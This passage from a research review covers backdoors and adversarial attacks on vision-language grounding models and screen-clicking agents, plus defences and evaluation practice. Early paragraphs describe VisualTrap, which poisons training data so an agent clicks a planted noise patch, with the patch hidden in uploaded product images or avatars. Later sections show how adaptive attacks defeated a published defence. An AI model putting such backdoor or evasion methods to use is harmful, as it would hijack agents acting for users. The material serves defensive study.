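Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, planted a simpler backdoor in models that choose where to click. They poisoned 10% of the grounding data used to train Qwen2-VL to make the model click a small patch of noise whenever one appeared, whatever the instruction. The 7-billion-parameter version clicked the patch 94.8% of the time, and its accuracy on clean screenshots was 78.7%, compared with 79.0% for a model trained only on clean data. Training only the image part on the poisoned data gave 95.9% success, and training only the language model gave 88.4%. The difference was larger after they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version on clean phone and web tasks, with success ranging from 74% to 92% for a backdoor in the image part and from 9% to 53% for one in the language model.

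A backdoor in the image part also survived further training on clean grounding data, even with half as much data as the original training used. When the backdoor was in the language model, training on 30% as much clean data as the original amount reduced the attack's success rate from about 80% to 40%. The downstream fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might erase the backdoor.

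An attacker also has to get the patch onto the screen. Shops and social networks display pictures that outsiders upload, and Ye and colleagues suggest hiding the patch in a product image or an avatar. Resizing could weaken it, though the attack remained effective when they scaled screenshots to between half and twice their size. *AgentRAE* (2026) argues that nobody can insert pixels into the screenshots that a phone's operating system draws, and uses notifications as triggers instead. This seems too strict, given that apps display uploaded pictures.

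### Checking whether the instruction still matters

In a model backdoored with VisualTrap, the instruction no longer affects the output when the patch is in the image, and newer defences check for this loss of influence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that triggers in backdoored LLaVA models drew attention away from the text and towards the part of the image containing the trigger. Changing the pixels hardly reduced the attack's success, but spreading attention evenly over the image stopped the attack. Their defence compares attention on the image with attention on the text, flags unusual cases and removes the image tokens that receive too much attention.

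They tested the defence on question answering and captioning, with backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence. Grounding may be harder to protect this way because a correct answer also depends on close attention to one region, so the defence might remove the object the user asked for. They also assumed that the attacker could alter only the small added components that users normally fine-tune, which excludes backdoors in the image encoder, such as VisualTrap's.

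Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested the influence of the instruction directly. Before the agent acts, their method replaces the user's instruction with requests to click other visible elements and measures how far this moves the internal vector from which the model begins its answer. It also blurs small regions of the screen one at a time and measures the same movement. The method raises an alarm if changing the instruction has unusually little effect or if blurring a single region has an unusually large effect. It sets the alarm threshold using clean screenshots, so that at most 1% of ordinary steps should raise a false alarm, provided they resemble those screenshots.

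One of the five test backdoors, similar to VisualTrap, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B click a randomly placed patch. On screens with the patch, the model's internal vector looked ordinary, and a simple search for outliers failed. But changing the instruction moved the vector much less than on clean screens.

Kou and colleagues chose the form of their score after seeing all five attacks, so it is uncertain how well the score would work on a new one. They say the hardest case would be a trigger spread over the whole screen, combined with a model trained to keep obeying replaced instructions. Unlike IAG, none of the five attacks generated a new trigger for each image. Blurring one region might do little against a trigger that covers the whole image, but a model that draws a box around the attacker's object for every phrase should still fail the instruction test.

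## Tests that change the referring expression

To detect a backdoor, Kou and colleagues change the instruction, keep the screenshot the same and check whether the model's response changes. Researchers have run similar tests on ordinary grounding models to find out which words of a phrase the models use. They often call these tests adversarial, meaning that the phrases are deliberately hard or reworded, not that anyone computes pixel noise.

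Changing only the phrase tests the association step more directly than a pixel attack does. Both cups are as recognisable as before because the image stays the same, so if the new phrase is clear, any new error comes from how the model handled the words. The box should stay where it was if the new phrase means the same thing, and move if it describes another object. A model that boxed the red cup for every phrase would seem perfectly robust if it were tested only on harmless rewording.

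### Same words, different order

"The cup left of the laptop" and "the laptop left of the cup" contain the same words but refer to different objects. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, measured how often RefCOCOg requires a model to use word order. They shuffled the words of all 9,602 test phrases and showed each one to five paid workers, along with the image and boxes around its objects. A phrase counted as easy if at least three workers chose the right box. 83.7% of the phrases were easy, which left 1,568 hard ones.

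The figure may understate how much word order matters, because people can often unscramble a sentence. A worker who reads "table red the on a cup" can rebuild the phrase before looking for the cup.

Akula and colleagues then built a test set called Ref-Adv from the hard phrases. Workers reused most of the important words in each phrase to describe the object that people had most often confused with the right one. "Bus in the middle of the crowd" became "The crowd that the bus is in the middle of". Other workers checked the new phrases, and 3,704 remained. On samples of 100, people found the right object for 98% of the easy phrases, 95% of the hard ones and 96% of the reworded ones.

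| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8% | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| CMN | 69.4% | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MAttNet | 78.5% | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 83.6% | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |

The models chose among human-drawn boxes, so badly placed boxes cannot explain the losses. Akula and colleagues put true performance 12% to 23% below reported figures, which matches the gap in percentage points between the full test set and the reworded phrases. The gap was smaller on the original hard phrases, from under one point for CMN to almost 13 for MAttNet. CMN scored much lower after rewording, which suggests that it had answered many hard phrases correctly without using their structure, perhaps by favouring objects that were common targets in training.

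GroundNet, CMN and MAttNet all have separate modules for parts of a phrase, such as its subject and its relation to other objects. ViLBERT, a transformer pre-trained on 3.3 million captioned images, has no such modules but did best of the four. It also lost the most accuracy, 12.2 points, when Akula and colleagues shuffled the words within each expression in the full test set. MAttNet lost 3.2 points and CMN lost 3.0. A small loss on this test means that the model made little use of word order, whereas a small loss under a pixel attack is a sign of robustness.

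Akula and colleagues tried two ways to make ViLBERT more sensitive to sentence structure. One was contrastive training, in which they gave the model mismatched combinations, such as an image and box with a phrase from another example, and penalised it for scoring a mismatch too high relative to the true combination. The better version raised accuracy on reworded phrases from 70.9% to 73.4% but lowered it on the full test set from 83.6% to 82.7%. The mismatches came from random examples, so most of the wrong phrases probably named other objects, and the model could reject them without considering word order.

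The other remedy was to train ViLBERT simultaneously on grounding and on 1.42 million questions from the GQA dataset about relations between objects. Accuracy rose by three points to 73.9% on reworded phrases, and it also rose to 73.8% on hard phrases and 84.3% on the full test set. It did not fall elsewhere, but accuracy on the hard phrases was still more than 12 points lower than on the easy ones.

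### Removing a property that the phrase can spare

Many phrases contain more detail than is needed to pick out the object. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, give the example "A white bird stands behind two brown birds". In their photograph, either "a white bird" or "a bird stands behind two brown birds" is enough to identify the bird, so a good model should find it from either phrase.

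Their method, PEELING, produces such phrases automatically. ChatGPT first separates the object ("bird") from its properties ("white" and "stands behind two brown birds"), and the program forms shorter combinations. A question-answering model, OFA-VQA, then answers three questions about the image for each shorter phrase: how many objects fit it, whether more than one does, and whether any of them is a reflection. PEELING keeps the phrase only if all three answers indicate a single real object. In a picture of two men jumping on skateboards, it can drop the skateboard from "a man in a red shirt jumping on a skateboard", but not the shirt. Counting the objects is enough because a true description still fits the original object after a property is removed, though it may then fit others as well.

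PEELING then translates the phrase into German and back, substitutes a synonym and adds a typing error. In one case, "blue bag with a D logo" became "blue bag" and then "blue hamdbag".

Chang and colleagues tested only one grounding model, OFA-VG. The last three columns of the table show what share of its original accuracy the model lost.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original phrases | Accuracy, PEELING | Loss, PEELING | Loss, removing properties only | Loss, rewording and typos only |
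|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 89.3% | 68.0% | 23.9% | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 84.4% | 64.0% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 17.4% |
| RefCOCOg | 86.5% | 72.7% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 7.7% |

Rewording and typing errors did more harm than removing properties. A failure on "hamdbag" may only show that the model cannot handle the misspelling, so the losses from removal alone are better evidence of which properties the model needs. Even these losses are uncertain. When Chang and colleagues checked samples of the final phrases by hand, about 8% did not correctly identify the object. The original accuracy also covers the whole test set, whereas PEELING can use only phrases that still identify the object after losing a property, which made up 46.2% of a sample. These two problems could perhaps account for all of the 4.6% loss on RefCOCOg.

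Fine-tuning OFA-VG on four fifths of the new phrases raised its accuracy on the remaining fifth from 68.1% to 80.5% for RefCOCO, from 64.0% to 86.9% for RefCOCO+, and from 72.9% to 91.8% for RefCOCOg. But Chang and colleagues split the phrases at random, so phrases about the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. On RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the fine-tuned model did better on altered phrases than the original model had done on unaltered ones, which makes it more likely that some of the gain came from having seen the photographs in training.

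### Phrases with nothing to spare

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, took the opposite approach and collected phrases in which every detail should be necessary. Their benchmark is unrelated to the 2020 dataset of the same name, which reworded RefCOCOg phrases. It has new phrases for 5,000 objects in photographs from MS COCO and OpenImages. The phrases average 11.5 words, and 21.25% contain an explicit negation such as "not".

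Each image has an average of 4.01 distractors, meaning other objects of the target's category, compared with 3.99 in RefCOCO. The main difference is that the new benchmark always includes a hard distractor, which fits only part of the description. If a desk held two red cups and two blue ones, and only one cup of each colour had a spoon in it, a suitable phrase would be "the red cup without a spoon". Dropping either detail would leave two possible cups.

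GPT-4o wrote most of the phrases. It first found the two most similar objects in an image, then listed what set the pair apart from the other objects and what distinguished the two from each other. It combined just enough of these details into a phrase. Three people checked each phrase, and Dong and colleagues kept those that all three accepted. Only 18.7% of the machine-written phrases passed.

They compared the new benchmark with the older ones by giving two models damaged phrases. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

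| Phrase given to the model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One descriptive detail removed | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| "The one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

With no description, the model found more than a third of the objects in the older datasets, presumably because people tend to describe prominent objects. Shuffling the words lowered its performance more on the new benchmark than on any of the others.

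Removing a detail gave a less convincing result. Dong and colleagues conclude that their benchmark has far fewer shortcuts, but accuracy fell by 6.4 points, compared with about five on the older datasets. If every detail were necessary, removing one would leave at least two objects that fit, and a model that chose between them by chance would lose about half of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept 89% of its original accuracy. Either many details were unnecessary, or the model was choosing the right object partly for other reasons, such as its size or position.

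Newer models also score much lower on Ref-Adv than on the RefCOCO datasets. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the Qwen3-VL models' average score over the three RefCOCO datasets. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, report the accuracy of Qwen3.6, a 2026 model, on RefCOCO+'s validation split. The Ref-Adv scores below come from a public subset of 1,142 phrases.

| Model | RefCOCO datasets | Ref-Adv subset |
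|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, thinking version | 84.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking version | 88.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.8% (RefCOCO+ only) | 65.1% |

The thinking versions write out their reasoning before they answer. This made them slightly worse on the older datasets but 12 to 21 points better on Ref-Adv, which suggests that the older phrases rarely require a model to check several details in turn. The smallest model's 23.5% is close to what larger models scored on the full benchmark with "the one" as the phrase.

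The best result Dong and colleagues report on the subset is 68.0%, from Qwen3.5-397B. The benchmark's project page, Northeastern University's *Ref-Adv* (2026), lists two scores for human experts on a random selection of phrases, 90.3% and 80.6%, so some phrases are difficult for people too. Averaged over three IoU thresholds, Qwen3.6 scored higher on phrases with a negation (57.5%) than on the others (48.7%), so negation does not seem to be the main difficulty.

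Dong and colleagues note that models often choose the hard distractor, though they give no count. These errors resemble the swap between two cups that would be the best evidence of a successful attack on the matching. But the models make them on clean images, so swaps under a pixel attack need to be compared with the errors the same model makes without one.

A model can also give the correct box despite intermediate errors, such as boxing the right cup for "the cup left of the laptop" without having found the laptop. In *ReferFlow*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore divide a complex phrase into steps and ask for a box at each one. They tested more than 20 multimodal language models, which had substantial difficulty locating the intermediate objects consistently.

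### Combining the answers of several models

Sato and colleagues tried to reduce errors on Ref-Adv without training any model further. Their method, FORUM, gives the image and phrase to three models from different families and compares the boxes they return. It groups boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5 and selects the group $R^*$ that contains boxes from the most models. It then returns the group's medoid, the box that overlaps most with the others:

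$$b^* = \arg\max_{c\in R^*}\ \sum_{c'\in R^*} \mathrm{IoU}(c,c')$$

In one example, the phrase describes a car that is not silver. One model boxes a silver car, but the other two agree on the right car, so FORUM discards the first model's box. The two remaining boxes overlap each other equally, so FORUM takes the one from whichever model comes first in a fixed order.

FORUM scored 55.4% on the Ref-Adv subset, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Its best member, Qwen3.6, scored 52.2% alone, and the published score for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B is 52.6%. When Sato and colleagues ran the larger model themselves, it scored 53.7%, which reduces FORUM's lead over it from 2.8 points to 1.7.

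Agreement between models mainly determines which object is chosen, while the medoid keeps the box tight. Averaging the coordinates of the selected boxes scored 70.2% at the usual threshold of 0.5, slightly above FORUM's 69.8%. But at a threshold of 0.9, averaging scored only 16.7%, compared with 37.2% for FORUM, because one of the three models draws loose boxes.

Agreement is informative because models from different families make different mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.47, compared with 0.63 for models from the same family. In a comparison with one box per model, three models from different families together scored 54.6%, three Qwen models 52.5%, and three answers from a single Qwen model 50.4%.

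FORUM cannot help when every model is wrong. It still failed on 30% of phrases at the 0.5 threshold, and in 72% of those failures none of the three models had found the object. In the remaining failures at least one model was right, but FORUM chose another box. Running three models per query also takes about 1.5 times as much computation as running the 397-billion-parameter model, though far less memory per machine. On RefCOCO+, where Qwen3.6 is much stronger than its partners, FORUM improved on it by only 0.7 to 2.2 points at the 0.5 threshold.

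The method might make pixel attacks harder, because a perturbation that fooled one model would often have to fool a second too. However, Sato and colleagues tested only unaltered images, and an attacker with the weights of two of the models could optimise one perturbation against both.

### From shortcuts to pixel attacks

Relying on shortcuts does not necessarily make a model easy to attack through the image, but it could. If a model finds the red cup from its colour alone, an attacker has to disturb only the colour. If the model also used the cup's position, that would still give the right answer some support.

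To change which of two cups a model chooses, an attacker has to overcome the margin between their scores, and a single strong cue can produce a larger margin than several weak ones. A model that uses fewer words of the expression can also give the attacker one less thing to target. If it ignores "left of the laptop", changing how it represents the laptop may not affect its choice of cup.

No published experiment appears to have tested the inference. Chang and colleagues compared PEELING with image changes on OFA-VG, using an artistic restyling and 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. The image changes reduced the model's accuracy less than PEELING's phrases did, which they took as a sign that it was robust to image changes. But none of the changes was computed to make the model fail. The screen model OS-Atlas also coped well with ordinary distortions, but computed perturbations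 harmed it far more. One defence for cross-attention models limits the influence of function words such as "the" and "of" under attack, but an experiment on shortcuts would have to compare phrases.

Such an experiment could sort phrases by whether the model still finds the object after a necessary detail is removed. It would then use PGD to try to move each box to another object of the same category, with the same budget for every phrase. The two groups would need similar margins and object sizes before the attack, because otherwise those could explain a difference between the groups. The 2026 Ref-Adv would suit this experiment well because every image contains a hard distractor that could serve as the target. The experiment could use only phrases that the model answers correctly on the clean image.

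## What the evaluation protocols measure

Testing only the phrases that a model answers correctly on clean images gives a different score from testing every phrase, even if the model's answers are identical. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 phrases correctly before an attack and 32 after it. For 12 of the original 80, it now returns the box that the attacker chose. Papers could report this result in at least five ways.

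| Measure | Calculation | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 32 of 100 | 32% | Gao and colleagues' untargeted attacks on MiniGPT-v2 |
| Accuracy lost | 80 − 32 | 48 points | Apparently Zhang, Yi and Sang's tests on ALBEF |
| Share of accuracy lost | 48 of 80 | 60% | Zhao and colleagues' untargeted attacks on screen models |
| Targeted success, all phrases | 12 of 100 | 12% | Gao and colleagues' corner attack |
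| Targeted success, phrases first correct | 12 of 80 | 15% | *MissClick* |

A stronger attack lowers the figure in the first row and raises the figures in all the others. Even the 60% can understate the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong, because an attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If 4 of the 32 answers that are correct after the attack were wrong before it, the attack made 52 of the original 80 wrong, or 65%.

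Other definitions ignore the correct answer. Luo and colleagues count an untargeted attack as a success if the model's text differs at all from its text for the clean image. Applied to box coordinates, this rule would count a shift of one unit as a success. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reproduces that work and gives the same definition, but in some of its own experiments it counts any incorrect answer as a success, even one that was already wrong and that the attack did not change.

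### Other choices that change the score

A box around the red cup can shift sideways by 33 pixels before it counts as an error at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but by only about 5 pixels at 0.9. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested adversarial patches at both thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-2B from 20.1% to 95.6%, but on InternVL3-2B only from 57.7% to 62.8%. InternVL3-2B usually returned no box when attacked, which counts as an error at any threshold. Qwen3-VL-2B therefore looks more robust than InternVL3-2B at 0.5 but less robust at 0.9.

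A language model may also write text that contains no usable box. Sato and colleagues note that the official scorer for the 2026 Ref-Adv benchmark gives such an answer zero, and Liang and colleagues treat it as a failure to find the object. Under either rule, garbled text counts as a success for an untargeted attack. If 10 of the 48 lost answers in the example were garbled and the scorer left them out, the relative loss would be 38 of 70, or 54%.

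The budget can matter more than either choice. In *MBA*, also titled *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on a referring segmentation model at four budgets. It succeeded 10.8% of the time at 4/255, 30.6% at 8/255, 48.4% at 12/255 and 63.5% at 16/255. Most attacks designed for single images on ALBEF used 2/255 and those on MiniGPT-v2 used 16/255, so comparing their results cannot show which model is more robust.

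Chen and colleagues also use an unusual definition of success, in which an attack succeeds if the model's outline contains fewer than 30% as many pixels as the true one, wherever those pixels are. If the model outlined the blue cup instead of the equally large red one, the attack would count as a failure. They also report the overlap with the true outline, which would be zero in that case.

Scores also depend on the attacker's access to the model. Luo and colleagues' altered images had a success rate close to zero on models with a very different design, and about 10% between the related models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. For query-based attacks, scores also depend on the number of queries. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that papers differ in how many queries they allow, whether they use full datasets, subsets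 or private images, and whether they attack all categories or only some. They consider it very difficult to compare attacks fairly from published figures alone.

### One phrase or many

An attacker who alters a photograph usually can't know what a user will ask about it. Luo and colleagues therefore tested in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) whether one altered image could make a model give the same answer to many prompts, a property they call cross-prompt transferability. On OpenFlamingo, with "unknown" as the target answer, an image optimised for a single prompt succeeded on only 22% of test prompts. Optimising the image over ten prompts raised the rate to 62%, and further prompts added little.

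Their Cross-Prompt Attack, CroPA, makes the prompts harder during optimisation. It adds a small change $\delta_t$ to the vectors that represent the prompt $t$, and this change works against the image perturbation $\delta_v$:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\ \max_{\delta_t}\ L\big(f(x+\delta_v,\ t+\delta_t),\ T\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the clean image, $T$ the target answer and $L$ a loss that is low when the model is likely to write $T$. The attacker takes several steps on the image for each step on the prompt, then discards the prompt changes and tests only the image. This raised the average success rate to 74%, with a range from 34% on requests for a caption to 98% on questions about the specific image. The altered prompt vectors were still closest to the original words, but no ordinary prompt has exactly those vectors, which may explain why adding more prompts did not have the same effect.

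Mittal and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar rates of 29% with one prompt, 61% with ten and 77% with CroPA. They then improved the attack's starting point by first moving the altered image's features towards those of an AI-generated picture of the target text. On BLIP-2, this raised the overall success rate from 82–85% to 88–93% for three target texts. They also report gains for two other texts, but the BLIP-2 baselines for those are identical in every column to their OpenFlamingo results, which suggests a copying error.

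The two papers' success rates for a single perturbation used on many images and many prompts are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues report rates near zero. Mittal and colleagues report 44%, or 71% when they blended images during optimisation, but their figures are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success.

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to referring segmentation. They optimised each image on one phrase per object and tested it on the remaining phrases, about four times as many. On RefCOCO with the model EVF-SAM, the attack succeeded 36.6% of the time when the image was optimised on a single phrase, 81.7% with several phrases, and 84.1% with several phrases and adversarial prompt changes. Most of the gain came from using several phrases. Those phrases also covered more of the objects, so the gain does not show that perturbations are specific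 to wording.

The wording of the request affected the attack success rate in Liang and colleagues' experiments. When they kept each patch the same but rephrased the request to find a person, the rate on InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%. On MiniCPM-V 4.6, which had seemed the most robust of their models at 9.2%, it rose to between 19.7% and 42.7%.

### Attacks designed around a defence

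Tests of defences also differ in whether they use an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the attacker to build this attack after the designers have fully specified the defence. Without an adaptive attack, a defence may look strong only because of gradient masking, where it makes the gradient noisy or misleading and PGD misses perturbations that would work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats tests without adaptive attacks as having very little value.

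The defence "ensemble everything everywhere" is a well-documented example. It feeds an image classifier noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then attacked it with methods chosen to suit its design. They used 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

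| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while computing the perturbation, then testing the resulting image against the full defence. The defence had made images that fool the model hard to find, but had not eliminated them.

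Attacks also need to be checked for errors. An error in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report let perturbations reach ten times the permitted size. The defence's author found it, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and measuring the perturbations with a separate program.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences even though the designers had all tried to test them with adaptive attacks. They argue that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be fitted to its defence. Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only kind of defence to have held up among those that offer no mathematical guarantee. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes it as robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly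 to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images.

These examples are classifiers, but defences for systems that match images and text can use similar techniques. The ImageBind defence that rebuilds each image and takes a vote, for example, also uses randomness. The CLIP defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) perturbs each image to counter a possible attack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that this defence gave only limited protection against PGD with 100 steps. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's image vectors, reports some robustness to adaptive attacks.

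### Patches worn by people

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues published a framework for comparing small vision-language models with object detectors under one attack, a patch on a person's clothing meant to stop a model from finding that person. They tested five vision-language models with at most 4 billion parameters, three detectors with fixed categories, and three detectors that accept text, including two versions of Grounding DINO.

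The attack optimises a separate patch for each model, using the model's weights and 1,324 photographs that each show one person. The patch is a square at the centre of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. The optimisation rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees, changes its brightness by up to 10%, and penalises unprintable colours and rough patterns. The attack lowers a detector's confidence in the person, or the probability that a language model begins a bounding box.

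A patch can also cause an error simply by covering part of the person. To remove this effect, they put a plain grey square in the same place and kept only the set $G$ of images in which the model still found the person. The conditional attack success rate (cASR) is the share of these that the adversarial patch breaks:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the model misses the person in image $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grey square makes a model miss 20 of 100 people and the adversarial patch makes it miss those 20 and 30 more. The ordinary success rate is 50%, but the conditional rate is 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

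They also sorted failures by whether the model returned no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. The table shows results for nine of the eleven models on 331 held-out photographs and 999 street images from Waymo, a driverless-car company.

| Model | cASR | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere | Waymo: cASR | Waymo: no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
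| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| Grounding DINO, base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
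| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Language models were not consistently safer than detectors. Liang and colleagues trace the type of failure mainly to the output format. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin a box with a particular token, so lowering that token's probability removes the box. The last three models in the table write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always return a box, even if it is wrong. A robot or car can notice a missing box more easily than a misplaced one, which looks like any other answer.

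The lower success rates on these three models may be due more to the attack's design than to the models' robustness. An attack designed to stop a model from outputting a box is poorly suited to a model that always outputs one, just as a token loss was to moving clicks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this kind of objective.

The results for Grounding DINO depend heavily on a confidence threshold. The 63.6% rate for the tiny version is based only on boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. At a threshold of 0.1, the rate was 4.5%, so the model usually still placed a box on the person, but with low confidence. REC uses the highest-scoring box whatever its confidence, so the same patch might do much less harm in that task.

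Despite the framework's name, Liang and colleagues added every patch digitally and never photographed a printed one, so their results cannot show how physical attacks differ from digital ones. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the two could differ because printing loses colours and fine detail, and because lighting, pose and camera angle change how the patch looks. They also describe real-world tests as exceptionally costly. One of the photograph collections shows people wearing shirts with adversarial patterns made for older detectors. All eleven models still found at least 95% of the people in its 41 held-out images, but these images do not test patches made for the newer models.

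### Separating a wrong match from damaged features

Every photograph in this framework contains only one person, so a misplaced box can't be around the wrong person. Distinguishing a wrong match from damaged features requires three controls and images with several objects.

One control is to run the perturbed image through an ordinary detector. If the detector still finds two cups and a laptop in the desk photograph, the perturbation has not made the objects unrecognisable in general. But it may still have ruined the grounding model's features, because PGD fits a perturbation to one model. A better control would use a detector with the same image encoder, or prompt the grounding model itself to find "a cup" and "a laptop".

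Testers should also use phrases that the attacker did not optimise for. Rewordings of "the cup left of the laptop" show whether the attack depends on exact wording, and phrases about other objects show whether it changed one match or many. A high cross-prompt success rate is evidence against a selective change, because it means the model gives the attacker's answer whatever the user asks.

Finally, testers should check whether the wrong box contains a real object. The table shows one way to read the three results together if an attack moves the box away from the red cup.

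| Objects still found by category | Phrases about other objects | Wrong box contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Still correct | Blue cup | The match changed for one phrase |
| Yes | Also give the blue cup | Blue cup | The attack favours one region for any text |
| Yes | Also give the same place | Bare desk | The attack dictates the coordinates |
| No | Mostly wrong | Anything | Damaged features |

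Published studies have run some of these tests. Chen and colleagues tested new phrases for the attacked objects, and Liang and colleagues tested rewordings and checked whether boxes landed on the patch. Luo and colleagues varied the prompts, as did Mittal and colleagues, but neither group tested grounding. The permuted attack on MiniGPT-v2 and the targeted attack in *MissClick* used real objects or screen elements as targets, but neither study reports tests with other phrases. The study of adversarial illusions ran an ordinary classifier on its altered images, but tested how whole images match texts, not how regions match phrases.

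## Defences in the vision encoder and in the cross-attention

Which part of the model needs protection depends on whether an attack damages the visual features or only changes how they are matched to words. JPEG compression and blur on screenshots, the rebuild-and-vote defence for ImageBind, and FORUM's comparison of several models all leave the attacked model unchanged. Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the vision encoder and is meant to keep an image's features stable when its pixels change. Function-word de-attention (FDA) changes the cross-attention, where a model such as ALBEF combines those features with the words of the phrase.

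### Training the encoder on perturbed images

Adversarial training needs a correct answer for every perturbed image, but CLIP has no fixed list of labels. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) used text instead. Their method, TeCoA, turns each category name into a short sentence, such as "a photo of a cup", and embeds it with CLIP's text encoder $g$, which stays fixed. Training then adjusts the image encoder $f$ to solve

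$$\min_f\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

where $t_y$ is the sentence for the correct category and the $t_k$ are the sentences for all the categories. PGD finds a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the correct sentence unlikely, and the training step then makes that sentence likely again.

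This loss suits classification better than grounding. A picture of a red cup and a picture of a blue cup have the same target sentence, so an encoder could achieve a low loss while giving the two cups almost the same vector.

FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) presented in *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one to solve

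$$\min_f\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The new encoder should give the perturbed image the vector that the old encoder gave the clean image. This preserves colour and other details as far as the original vector contained them. It also lets a developer put the new encoder into an existing multimodal language model without retraining the rest. Sim-CLIP (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) has the same aim but compares the vectors of clean and perturbed images by cosine similarity.

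### Which robust encoders work inside a language model

Staying close to CLIP's original vectors may also limit how robust an encoder can become. Malik, Naseer and Khan examined this limit in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by training LLaVA separately with robust encoders that other researchers had trained without this restriction.

They first used a cheaper test to predict which encoders would work. It learns a single matrix $W$ that converts a robust encoder's vectors $\phi_r(x)$ into CLIP's vectors $\phi_c(x)$:

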